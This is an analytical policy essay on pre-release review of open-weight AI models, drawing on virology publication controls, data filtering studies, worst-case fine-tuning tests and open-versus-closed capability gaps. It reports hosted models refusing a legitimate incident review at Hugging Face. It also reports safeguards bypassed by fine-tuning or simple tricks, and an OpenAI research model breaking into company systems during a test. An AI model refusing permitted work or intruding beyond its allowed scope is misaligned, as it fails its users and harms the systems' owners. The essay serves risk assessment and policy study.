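In January 2018, *PLOS ONE* published a paper by David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta, who had rebuilt the horsepox virus from pieces of DNA ordered by post. Horsepox is not known to be dangerous to people and may be extinct in nature, but it is a close relative of smallpox, which had been eradicated by 1980. Critics feared that the paper would help somebody recreate smallpox in the same way. The researchers wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, and argued that their work only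 confirmed what experts already believed was possible.

American funding rules did not apply to the project, because it took place in Canada and a private company, Tonix Pharmaceuticals, paid for it. Evans had told a WHO committee about the result in late 2016, so it was known more than a year before the paper came out. Two other journals rejected the manuscript, but *PLOS ONE*'s dual-use committee decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. A paper needs only one willing journal to be published. The episode also strengthened the case for screening DNA orders, because screening can stop someone who already has the paper from obtaining the DNA.

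Journals seldom face such decisions, or seldom notice them. The American Society for Microbiology received around 14,000 manuscripts in 2002, soon after it started screening. Its editors gave extra scrutiny to a few hundred about especially dangerous microbes and referred two to the society's publications board. In 2011 David Resnik, an ethicist at the NIH, and colleagues published a survey of biomedical journals. Of the 155 that replied, 12 had a written policy on dual-use research and nine had reviewed any such research in the previous five years. These figures are old and don't include dangerous papers that editors failed to recognise, but they suggest that refusals on security grounds are very rare.

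### Why the manuscript stage is late

By the time the NSABB saw the bird flu papers, the viruses existed in two laboratories. The researchers, journal referees and board members knew the methods, and a conference audience had heard the main result. Refusing publication would have kept the details from a wider public, but anyone who knew the approach worked had a reason to try it. The board noted that both teams had used well-known techniques and that other laboratories were likely to consider similar experiments.

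Withholding part of a paper can sometimes work. In 2013 researchers in California reported what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin, but left out its gene sequence because they knew of no antitoxin that worked against it. Later tests found that an existing antitoxin did. Secrecy had two advantages in this case that it lacked for the bird flu papers. Outsiders couldn't easily work out the withheld information, a single sequence from a rare strain, and the reason for withholding it would end once an effective antitoxin was found.

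The NSABB itself argued that institutions should identify such problems early in the research rather than when a manuscript is ready. American policy has moved that way since, and by 2026 nearly all its requirements applied before or during the experiment.

### Review before training

Reviewing an AI model before training is the counterpart of reviewing biological research when it is funded. Reviewers could examine the planned computing power, the training data and the skills the developer wants the model to have. The developer could still change the plan, for example by filtering dangerous biology out of the training data, or decide in advance to host the model without releasing its weights.

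The results of training an AI model are probably harder to predict than those of a biology experiment. A virologist's proposal names the virus and usually the property under study. The developer of a general-purpose model wants it to get better at almost everything, and may learn only from tests that it has also become good at something dangerous. An equivalent of the 24-hour rule would help by requiring a developer who found an alarming ability partway through training to pause and report it.

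The larger obstacle is that American biology policy works mainly as a condition on federal grants. A university that breaks it can lose funding for years, but institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the 2026 policy. That policy states that stopping the same research nationwide, including privately funded work, would take new legislation.

Leading AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so threatening to withhold research grants would have little effect on them. The National Science Foundation does help fund the open models of Ai2, a non-profit institute, and could attach conditions to that funding. But those models are far from the most capable, and the conditions would not affect Moonshot AI or DeepSeek. Congress could require review of privately funded AI training, as it could for privately funded virology, but it has passed no law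 requiring either.

Even where the biology policy applies, it places few restrictions on AI models. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that federally funded scientists must follow the policy if they plan to make a dangerous virus that a computer designed. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, such as building the model that designed the virus, unless a country or organisation on the government's list of concern is involved. An interagency group is to monitor AI in biology, but the policy does not set up a review of models before developers publish the weights.

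### The American review of frontier models

The US government has a separate review for advanced AI models. The executive order of 2 June 2026 gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a framework for giving the government early access, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order creates no licensing system, according to another law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026).

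The White House showed the framework to selected companies on 4 August but did not publish it, so outsiders know it mainly from people who were briefed. By their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. It excludes open models and includes a statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told companies they might add open-weight models later. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret in September. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, described a coalition from left and right that wanted it published, and noted that most open-source developers had not been shown it.

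Officials asked for models as close to release as possible rather than early versions, so the framework's review comes at the equivalent of the manuscript stage, when most of the money has been spent and the launch is near. The framework also leaves out the weeks before an open-weight model's release, even though those weeks are the last chance to correct a missed danger, whereas a developer can still correct a hosted model after release.

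Supporters of the exclusion argue that open developers tend to be smaller and are trying to catch up. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports the view that they benefit from fewer obstacles. Supporters also argue that open weights help with safety research and defence. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, notes that companies can build cyber defences on open weights without sending sensitive data to an outside provider. Finally, they say a voluntary American review would do little about Chinese models. Companies cooperate to stay in the government's "good graces", according to a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and a company in Beijing has much less reason to seek them.

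Critics reply that the exclusion leaves out the models that worry Washington most, the Chinese open releases that come close to the American frontier. The exclusion may not help open developers either, because customers could come to prefer closed models that look government-approved. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, adds that a danger does not depend on a company's business model. In August Meta disclosed that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's system during a test. Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting that version from the same testing for that reason.

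The two sides disagree most about whether reviewing an open model would achieve anything. Opponents say that testing its safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, by fine-tuning the models or by training a new model on their answers. This understates the difference, since a company hosting a closed model can watch for such attempts and block them. A better answer is that reviewers should test an open model after training away its refusals, because that is the version a criminal would use. If that version is not dangerous, the developer can release the model with more confidence.

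Opponents also say that a ban on a model that failed safety checks could not be enforced, because copies spread around the world within minutes. MacCarthy proposes banning such models from Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, which would make them unattractive to ordinary businesses. He would also make safety checks a condition of access to the American market. He hopes these measures would give China a reason to cooperate. The bans, like earlier removals from hosting sites, would mainly deter casual users. The argument about copies does not apply before the first upload, when an American developer holds the only copies.

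At that point a model is in some ways easier to contain than the bird flu results were. People who hear a talk about a new virus may remember enough to repeat the work, but nobody can memorise a model's several trillion weights. The developer can also let approved hospitals or security teams use the model on its own servers without giving them the weights, whereas the NSABB had no channel for partial sharing. A late review could therefore still prevent an irreversible release if the weights haven't leaked and the developer agrees to wait or is legally required to.

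## Testing a model and leaving out dangerous knowledge before release

A developer who finds a danger in an unpublished model may be able to release the model without the dangerous part instead of withholding all of it. This approach, called redaction, worked for the botulinum toxin paper but failed for the H5N1 bird flu papers.

A weights file is harder to redact than a paper because a model's knowledge of viruses is spread across billions of numbers that the model also uses for other tasks. Developers can instead remove dangerous material, such as instructions for making a virus, from the training data, and then test whether the model learned it anyway.

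### Ignorance and refusal

A model may fail to answer a dangerous question because it never learned the answer, or because its developer trained it to refuse. Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals and recover the knowledge.

Some developers try to erase dangerous knowledge after the main training, which researchers call unlearning, but the results have been poor. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, cite many studies in which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (each one an adjustment of the weights) or fewer brought the knowledge back. The team therefore tried to keep the knowledge out from the start.

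### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

The team, mainly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, trained several models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). The models differed in which documents the team had removed from their training data.

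The filter searched for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. It flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms, and about 8% of the documents did. The strict version removed every flagged document. A milder version, used for the last phase of training, passed the flagged documents to a small program trained to tell worrying biology from ordinary biology, and removed about 5% of that phase's documents. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

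The main test was a set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons but harmless in itself. The team noticed that always picking the longest answer scored 46%, when blind guessing should score 25%. It therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably lower their scores on tests of reading, common sense and knowledge outside biology.

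The team then tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, over ten times more than the best protections added after training could withstand. They also still lacked the knowledge after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly broke those protections. This matters because honest users could otherwise weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

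The filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, and did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. An extra technique that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when a model was both fine-tuned and given a helpful passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage could read it themselves, but a beginner may need a model to explain it.

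### What it costs to undo a filter

The 305 million tokens are only about 0.06% of the amount used to train the models. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be a bigger obstacle, since the makers of their question set and the documents behind it had spent over $200,000. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing needed to reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 if suitable data were available. So the filter mainly stops people who lack the data or the skill.

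Better filters may increase the computing power a model needs to gain dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a history article mentioning a disease would lose only the medical words. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with at most 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show real dangerous abilities. The largest model trained on token-filtered data predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent figure was only about a 30th. Both methods worked better as models grew.

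In their experiment, the models trained with token filtering also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered ones did. This eased a worry that a model has to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering and trained their models to be bad at medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A model with about a billion weights then needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning on medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

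That is a twentyfold improvement, but two million tokens is only about as much text as fifteen or twenty novels. The figures are far below those in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because predicting the wording of a medical paper is easier than answering questions about it. Comparisons of such results need to account for which ability the attacker was trying to restore.

### Models of genes and proteins

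Some biological models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and their developers usually publish the weights. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) describes filtering viral sequences out of the training data as the default precaution for genome models.

The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left viruses that infect animals, plants and people out of its training data. The model was still useful for other work. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* describes how researchers used it to help design viruses that attack *E. coli* bacteria, which could lead to treatments for antibiotic-resistant infections.

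In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning could restore knowledge left out of a model's training. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on some viruses and tested it on related viruses they had held back. After less than an hour of fine-tuning on one processor, the model predicted sequences from a held-back species as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training. With more distant relatives it improved only a little or not at all. Removing one dangerous species from the training data therefore achieves very little if its close relatives remain in public databases.

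No version of Evo 2 was trained on unfiltered data, so nobody can say exactly how much ability the filter removed. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training protein models of several sizes both with and without viral proteins. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at handling them, especially the larger models, but left their ability with other proteins almost unchanged. However, fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, this cost at most about $80 in computing.

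The cost of recovering the filtered knowledge rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. That cost excludes the work of finding the data, but most viral protein sequences are public. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters misuse of these models but doesn't block it. That seems right, and the delay is worth having because filtering affects other users so little.

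### Testing the most dangerous version

Developers of open-weight models have often tested only whether the model they release refuses dangerous requests. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version it could and tested that instead, an approach called worst-case testing.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They made a version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, that did not refuse requests. They trained it further on biology, with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking puzzles.

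The team mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level when it gives beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The team also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four sets of biology questions and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest open model. On questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, gpt-oss clearly beat other open models even before the extra training, but on most of the tests some existing open model already scored close to the ordinary gpt-oss. In further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the altered version roughly matched o3.

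The hacking training barely helped. No model, including o3, completed any of the exercises in a simulated computer network without hints.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers reviewed these results and concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" in either field, and OpenAI released the weights.

The study also found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, even though OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the gpt-oss training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. OpenAI had not made the same cut for o4-mini. Halving a dataset may remove too little, since a fact that appears in many documents will still appear in the remaining half.

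### How far to trust a worst-case test

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models was cautious in one respect, because OpenAI gave the harmful training only to gpt-oss. It therefore probably underestimated what the other models could do and overestimated what gpt-oss added.

The result is good evidence that in August 2025 a very capable team could not make gpt-oss much more dangerous than o3. It is weaker evidence about later years, because the weights stay available while attackers' methods improve. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple software around the model and acknowledged that more elaborate software had improved results elsewhere. Many hacking attempts failed because the model wasted time on slow commands or abandoned good ideas too early, and better software might prevent some of these failures without changing the weights.

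They also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve three quarters of them. That many attempts could alert the owner of a live system, but someone using their own computer to search open-source code for flaws can keep trying.

Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". This is a little too strong, since a model that fails badly at every relevant task is probably safe for now. But a developer should leave a wide margin below the danger level to allow for better methods later. OpenAI could help others choose that margin by retesting the same gpt-oss weights each year with newer methods.

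The result also depends on the assumed attacker. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. It noted that the study did not cover the possibility of a biology start-up heavily retraining gpt-oss and then publishing the new weights for others to build on. Zhang proposes that developers state the assumed attacker's skills, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before they run the tests.

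METR's review improved the study. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations and at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. But OpenAI did not publish the scores that would have counted as "High" or show them to METR, so outsiders could not check how close the model came to that level. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's account before publication.

Other developers did not necessarily follow OpenAI's example. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable open models within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. Z.AI has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach, at least in its written policy. Its framework, written with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, describes worst-case testing as necessary before release and calls for stricter danger levels for open models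 than for hosted ones. Tse and colleagues add that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open weights, so developers have no shared standard for passing adversarial tests, even where EU law requires them.

### The UK institute's ranking

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares the available safeguards and names filtering the training data and full-access audits as two of the most important. In a full-access audit, testers can modify the model as an attacker would, so they can test the worst case.

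| Safeguard | The institute's assessment |
|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Among the most important, for reducing the risk |
| Full-access audits | Among the most important, for measuring the risk |
| Fine-tuning meant to resist tampering | Easily undone in minutes with dozens of examples |
| Marks that help trace a model | Useful, but people can get around them with some effort |
| Content filters supplied with the model | Trivial to switch off, but useful against accidents and unskilled misuse |
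| Release in stages | Lets the developer watch for problems before the full release |
| Withdrawing and replacing a model | Cannot undo a release, but can slow its spread |
| Not releasing the weights | A strong defence against many risks |

These are the best guesses of the institute's technical staff, some of whom worked on *Deep Ignorance*. The institute published them soon after that study and before the protein experiments. Its staff also took part in those experiments, which led to the conclusion that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard. Filtering is probably still worthwhile for large language models, where suitable data for undoing it are harder to collect, but the case is much weaker for protein models because such data are available in public databases.

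### Skills that a filter cannot separate

Filtering suits knowledge that is precise, appears in relatively few documents and has few other uses. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why it works for facts about biological threats but not for behaviour such as toxic language, which a model can pick up without precise knowledge. Similarly, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) judge in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that removing a whole field of science or engineering protects a model better than removing a niche topic.

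Removing a whole field of knowledge from a model makes it less useful to vaccine researchers, who need much of the same biology that terrorists would. Maiwald and colleagues describe a possible compromise, in which a developer trains a model so that the dangerous knowledge sits in a small, removable set of weights. The developer could publish the model without those weights and host the complete version for approved laboratories.

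Knowledge of hacking is much harder to leave out. To fix a security flaw, a programmer has to recognise it and often reproduce the attack, as PHP's security team does with the reports it receives. Training that makes a model good at this work also makes it useful to attackers. A developer could exclude hacking manuals and collections of exploits from the training data, but a model that is good at analysing code may still be able to work out attacks. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

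The gpt-oss study found that most of the model's failures at hacking were general ones, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools. Developers are working to correct these faults because customers want reliable assistants, and no filter for hacking material would stop the improvements from also making the model better at hacking. If a worst-case test shows that a model is dangerously good at hacking, its developer has no harmless version to publish instead. The developer can offer the model only as a hosted service, or give defenders time to repair their systems before releasing the weights.

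## Whether withholding one model changes what others can obtain

A developer who keeps a hacking model on its own servers protects very few people if criminals can download an equally good one from a competitor. Every rule that acts before a release has this weakness, including export licences, injunctions, embargoes and safety reviews. For example, the American government dropped its case to stop the *Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb after a newspaper printed much the same information.

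The argument for withholding a model rests on four premises:

1. The people who would misuse the model can't get it while its developer holds it back.
2. Nothing else they can get would serve them nearly as well.
3. The delay prevents harm, for instance because defenders use the time to repair their systems.
4. The harm prevented is greater than what everybody else loses by not having the model.

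Theft can make the first premise false, and slow patching can make the third false. The dispute in 2026 has mostly been about the second premise, because Chinese companies published several open-weight models with strong hacking capabilities within a few months.

### Marginal risk and foreign availability

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) measure a release's marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what is already possible with closed models and older technology such as web search. They looked at research on seven kinds of misuse, including scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most studies had not clearly made this comparison. A study might show that an open model explains how to grow a virus, but not check how far someone would get with a search engine.

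They proposed a framework for doing better, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps. In a recent experiment that can serve as an example, Ament, Edelman and Barry gave Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). The model worked backwards from the fixes and built attacks on six recent Firefox releases. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read a victim's files and steal saved passwords.

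| Step | Firefox example |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | A criminal wants passwords from people who visit a website |
| Risk without open models | Skilled attackers can already compare old and new code to see what a fix changed |
| Existing defences | Browser updates |
| Evidence of added risk | GLM-5.3 could carry out the attack for $1,000 of computing |
| Difficulty of defending | Mozilla could shorten the wait between publishing a fix and sending it out |
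| Uncertainty and assumptions | Other available models might do the same at a similar price |

The last row matters most here. Publishing GLM-5.3 added little to this danger if an older open model could build the same attacks for $2,000, but a great deal if no other available model could build them.

Export law has a narrower version of the idea, called foreign availability. Under part 768 of the US export rules, it exists when a country can get an item of comparable quality from a non-US source in large enough quantities to make the US control ineffective. The Commerce Department then normally lifts the control, though the president can keep it for national security reasons. In 1989 the department used this test to lift controls on exports of a common class of desktop computer to the Soviet bloc, over the Defense Department's objections.

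Weights can be copied at will, so a foreign model can always be supplied in sufficient quantity. It therefore makes an American control pointless only if its quality is comparable to that of the controlled model, and quality is the only test. The US rule of January 2025 on closed weights was based on similar reasoning, since its threshold would rise as developers published better models.

### How far open models trail closed ones

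The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking weak cryptography. Eighteen of them need only a general technical background, and eight usually need more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI then looked for closed models with a similar success rate and compared release dates. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had a success rate similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February.

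The higher figure comes from simulated company networks. In one, The Last Ones, an attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had far fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also had no active defenders.

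Both comparisons involve closed models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict how soon open models would make the same jump. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had not made it by July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. When tested on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average.

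Newer estimates of the gap between open and closed models in hacking are no lower. In October, Barry compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models for the research group Epoch AI and found a lag of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The gap in general ability is smaller. Epoch AI reports an average of four months since January 2026, although CAISI placed GLM-5.2 six months behind in its own tests.

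| Estimate | Open model | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Best at the time | General | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |

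Estimates of the gap differ partly because people measure it at different times. According to Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December no open model had beaten it, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The gap keeps growing until the next good open release, when it drops.

Biases also affect the measured gap between open and closed models in both directions. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a score has often been a little lucky. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so the lucky one is more likely to be closed, which makes the gap look too big. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. But closed developers may have had equally good models in private for some time before releasing them, which would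 make the gap look too small.

In hacking, the ability that worries governments most, open models probably still trail the best closed ones by about half a year. Withholding the world's best hacking model might therefore keep that level of skill from most people for around six months, but withholding a model no better than the best open one achieves almost nothing. Only a handful of companies make the leading open models, so the gap would widen if two or three of them stopped publishing.

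### When publication helps defenders more

Even a release that gives attackers something new can improve security if it helps defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that an attacker gains little from a publication if they would have found the information anyway, or if they lack the skill and equipment to use it. The attackers who gain most are therefore those who can use the work but could not have produced it themselves.

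How much publication helps defenders depends on how many more people will work on a solution afterward, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. A warning helps most when it reveals a danger people hadn't thought of, and much less when there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology.

This is largely why Shevlane and Dafoe thought software disclosure was a poor guide for AI. In 2019 researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code so that others could develop defences. They argued that attackers could easily build their own model, that defenders need to know about the attack, and that secrecy doesn't work. Those would have been good reasons to disclose a software flaw, but, as with GPT-2, no patch could protect readers. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably brings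 smaller security benefits in AI than in software.

Their warning applies less strongly to the hacking models of 2026. These models attack software, which people can repair, and the same model that finds a flaw can often help fix it. The warning still applies to models that help with biological viruses or fraud.

Shevlane and Dafoe's rule that researchers should ask what would be right for the whole field also affects how to measure marginal risk. Suppose each of ten open releases makes criminals 10% more productive than the previous one did. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release added little, but together the ten releases make criminals about 2.6 times as productive (1.1^10 ≈ 2.6).

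Their rule makes sense where a field can agree on common standards. A single company that follows it but can't influence its competitors may give up the benefits of a release without preventing any harm. A regulator that covers many developers is better placed to apply the rule, and should probably look at the total effect of several years' releases as well as the marginal risk of each.

### Who has to wait

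Withholding a model doesn't delay everyone equally. A spy agency may be able to steal the weights, while a small hospital has to wait until somebody publishes a similar model. This difference is central to the welfare model that Commey used to compare release policies. The model covers sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers who need something cheap and easy, and defenders spread across many organisations. The main variables are:

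- λ, the yearly rate at which a group finds an adequate substitute by any route, including theft, distillation and foreign releases, so that its average wait is 1/λ years
- q, how much the model would add to the group's abilities
- m, the yearly cost of opportunistic misuse
- b, the yearly value of other benefits, such as privacy and competition
- I, a one-time loss that reflects the fact that nobody can undo a release
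- ρ, the discount rate, which gives later years less weight

Release gives a group something new only if it would otherwise still be waiting. After *t* years, the expected gain from having released the model is

q × e^(−λt)

Here e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have no substitute. With Commey's illustrative rates and a model equally useful to everyone (q = 1), the gains after one year are as follows.

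| Group | λ | Average wait without release | Gain from release after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | Near 0 | Very long | Nearly 1 |

The main result is that restriction gives sophisticated attackers more time with the technology than defenders if and only if attackers find substitutes faster. They do in the example, so release adds more to the defenders. The result reverses if, for instance, defenders need eight months on average and sophisticated attackers need five years. Release then adds 0.82 to the attackers and 0.22 to the defenders.

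Even where attackers are faster, releasing a model isn't necessarily better, because opportunistic attackers gain the most. They are also the attackers removable safeguards are most likely to stop.

Commey also considers a hostile state that already has an equally good model, which is close to foreign availability. Withholding the model no longer affects that state. Releasing it with safeguards is then better than keeping it hosted if

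(extra other benefits) + (harm that defenders prevent) − (extra opportunistic misuse) > ρ × I

Commey's baseline values give 0.26 a year for the other benefits, 0.21 for the extra misuse, and 0.35 × 0.38 ≈ 0.13 for the right-hand side, all in arbitrary units. Release is therefore better if the defenders prevent more than about 0.08 of harm a year. If opportunistic misuse were twice as harmful, they would have to prevent about 0.29. A foreign substitute therefore weakens the case for withholding a model but doesn't settle it, because a technology available to a state's spies isn't necessarily available to every fraudster.

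The model assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, which fits the current situation badly because everyone can download a new Moonshot model on the day it is posted. If an equally capable open model reliably arrives within six months, nobody waits longer than that for a substitute, and differences between the groups matter only until then. Expensive hardware can still mean that one group can run the downloaded model and the other can't. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running Kimi K3, which a criminal gang or a foreign government is more likely to be able to afford than a village clinic.

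Nobody has measured most of the inputs, including how long sophisticated attackers really take to find a substitute.

### The dispute after Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, offered it as a hosted service at once and published the weights on 27 July. Four days earlier, UK AISI and CAISI had reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in their tests. Z.AI was more careful with GLM-5.3 in August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art.

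Anthropic made the most detailed case that such releases are dangerous. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete attacks by itself. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) gives its score as 50 successes in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they accepted that defenders could use the model too.

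The comparison of safeguards is more relevant to casual attackers than to skilled ones, who could have removed the refusals by fine-tuning, however good they were. Anthropic also sells hosted models and would gain from limits on open competitors. But CAISI, which doesn't sell models, also assessed GLM-5.3's hacking ability and ranked it first among open-weight models. According to Commey, Anthropic's general position is that regulation should become stricter as models become more capable.

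Anthropic's account also shows that withholding a model for a few months can have a real benefit. Between April and the arrival of GLM-5.3, the organisations in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, although fixing many of them will have taken longer than finding them.

Opponents of restrictions point to the lack of known disasters. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, cited by Blanco, says that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is weak evidence against predictions of immediate catastrophe. When criminals run a model on their own machines, no company has a record of what they asked it, so investigators may never learn which model they used. A month is also a short time to plan a serious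 attack.

Others stress what people would lose. Mozilla reported in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against one. It also describes farmers in East Africa who use a small open model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava plants without an internet connection. Few people want to ban such a model, though, and a rule aimed at the most capable hacking models wouldn't affect it.

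Saxe's complaint in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* is closer to Commey's argument. He expected a black market to grow around open models while most defenders had no access to Mythos, the best closed model. He thought the restrictions were hindering defenders rather than attackers.

An incident at Hugging Face that July gave this complaint some support. An autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the company's systems, and the response team wanted to use AI to review more than 17,000 recorded events. The team first tried leading hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then completed the review with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept sensitive evidence inside the company.

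OpenAI later identified the main intruder as one of its unreleased research models, which it had been running with reduced safeguards in a hacking test. Keeping that model's weights private did not stop it from doing harm. Commey cautions that the incident doesn't show that publishing the weights would have prevented the break-in, or how much GLM-5.2 contributed. The team might have managed with a hosted model if its provider had offered an emergency mode for verified investigators. Hugging Face recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a tested model of one's own ready for such incidents.

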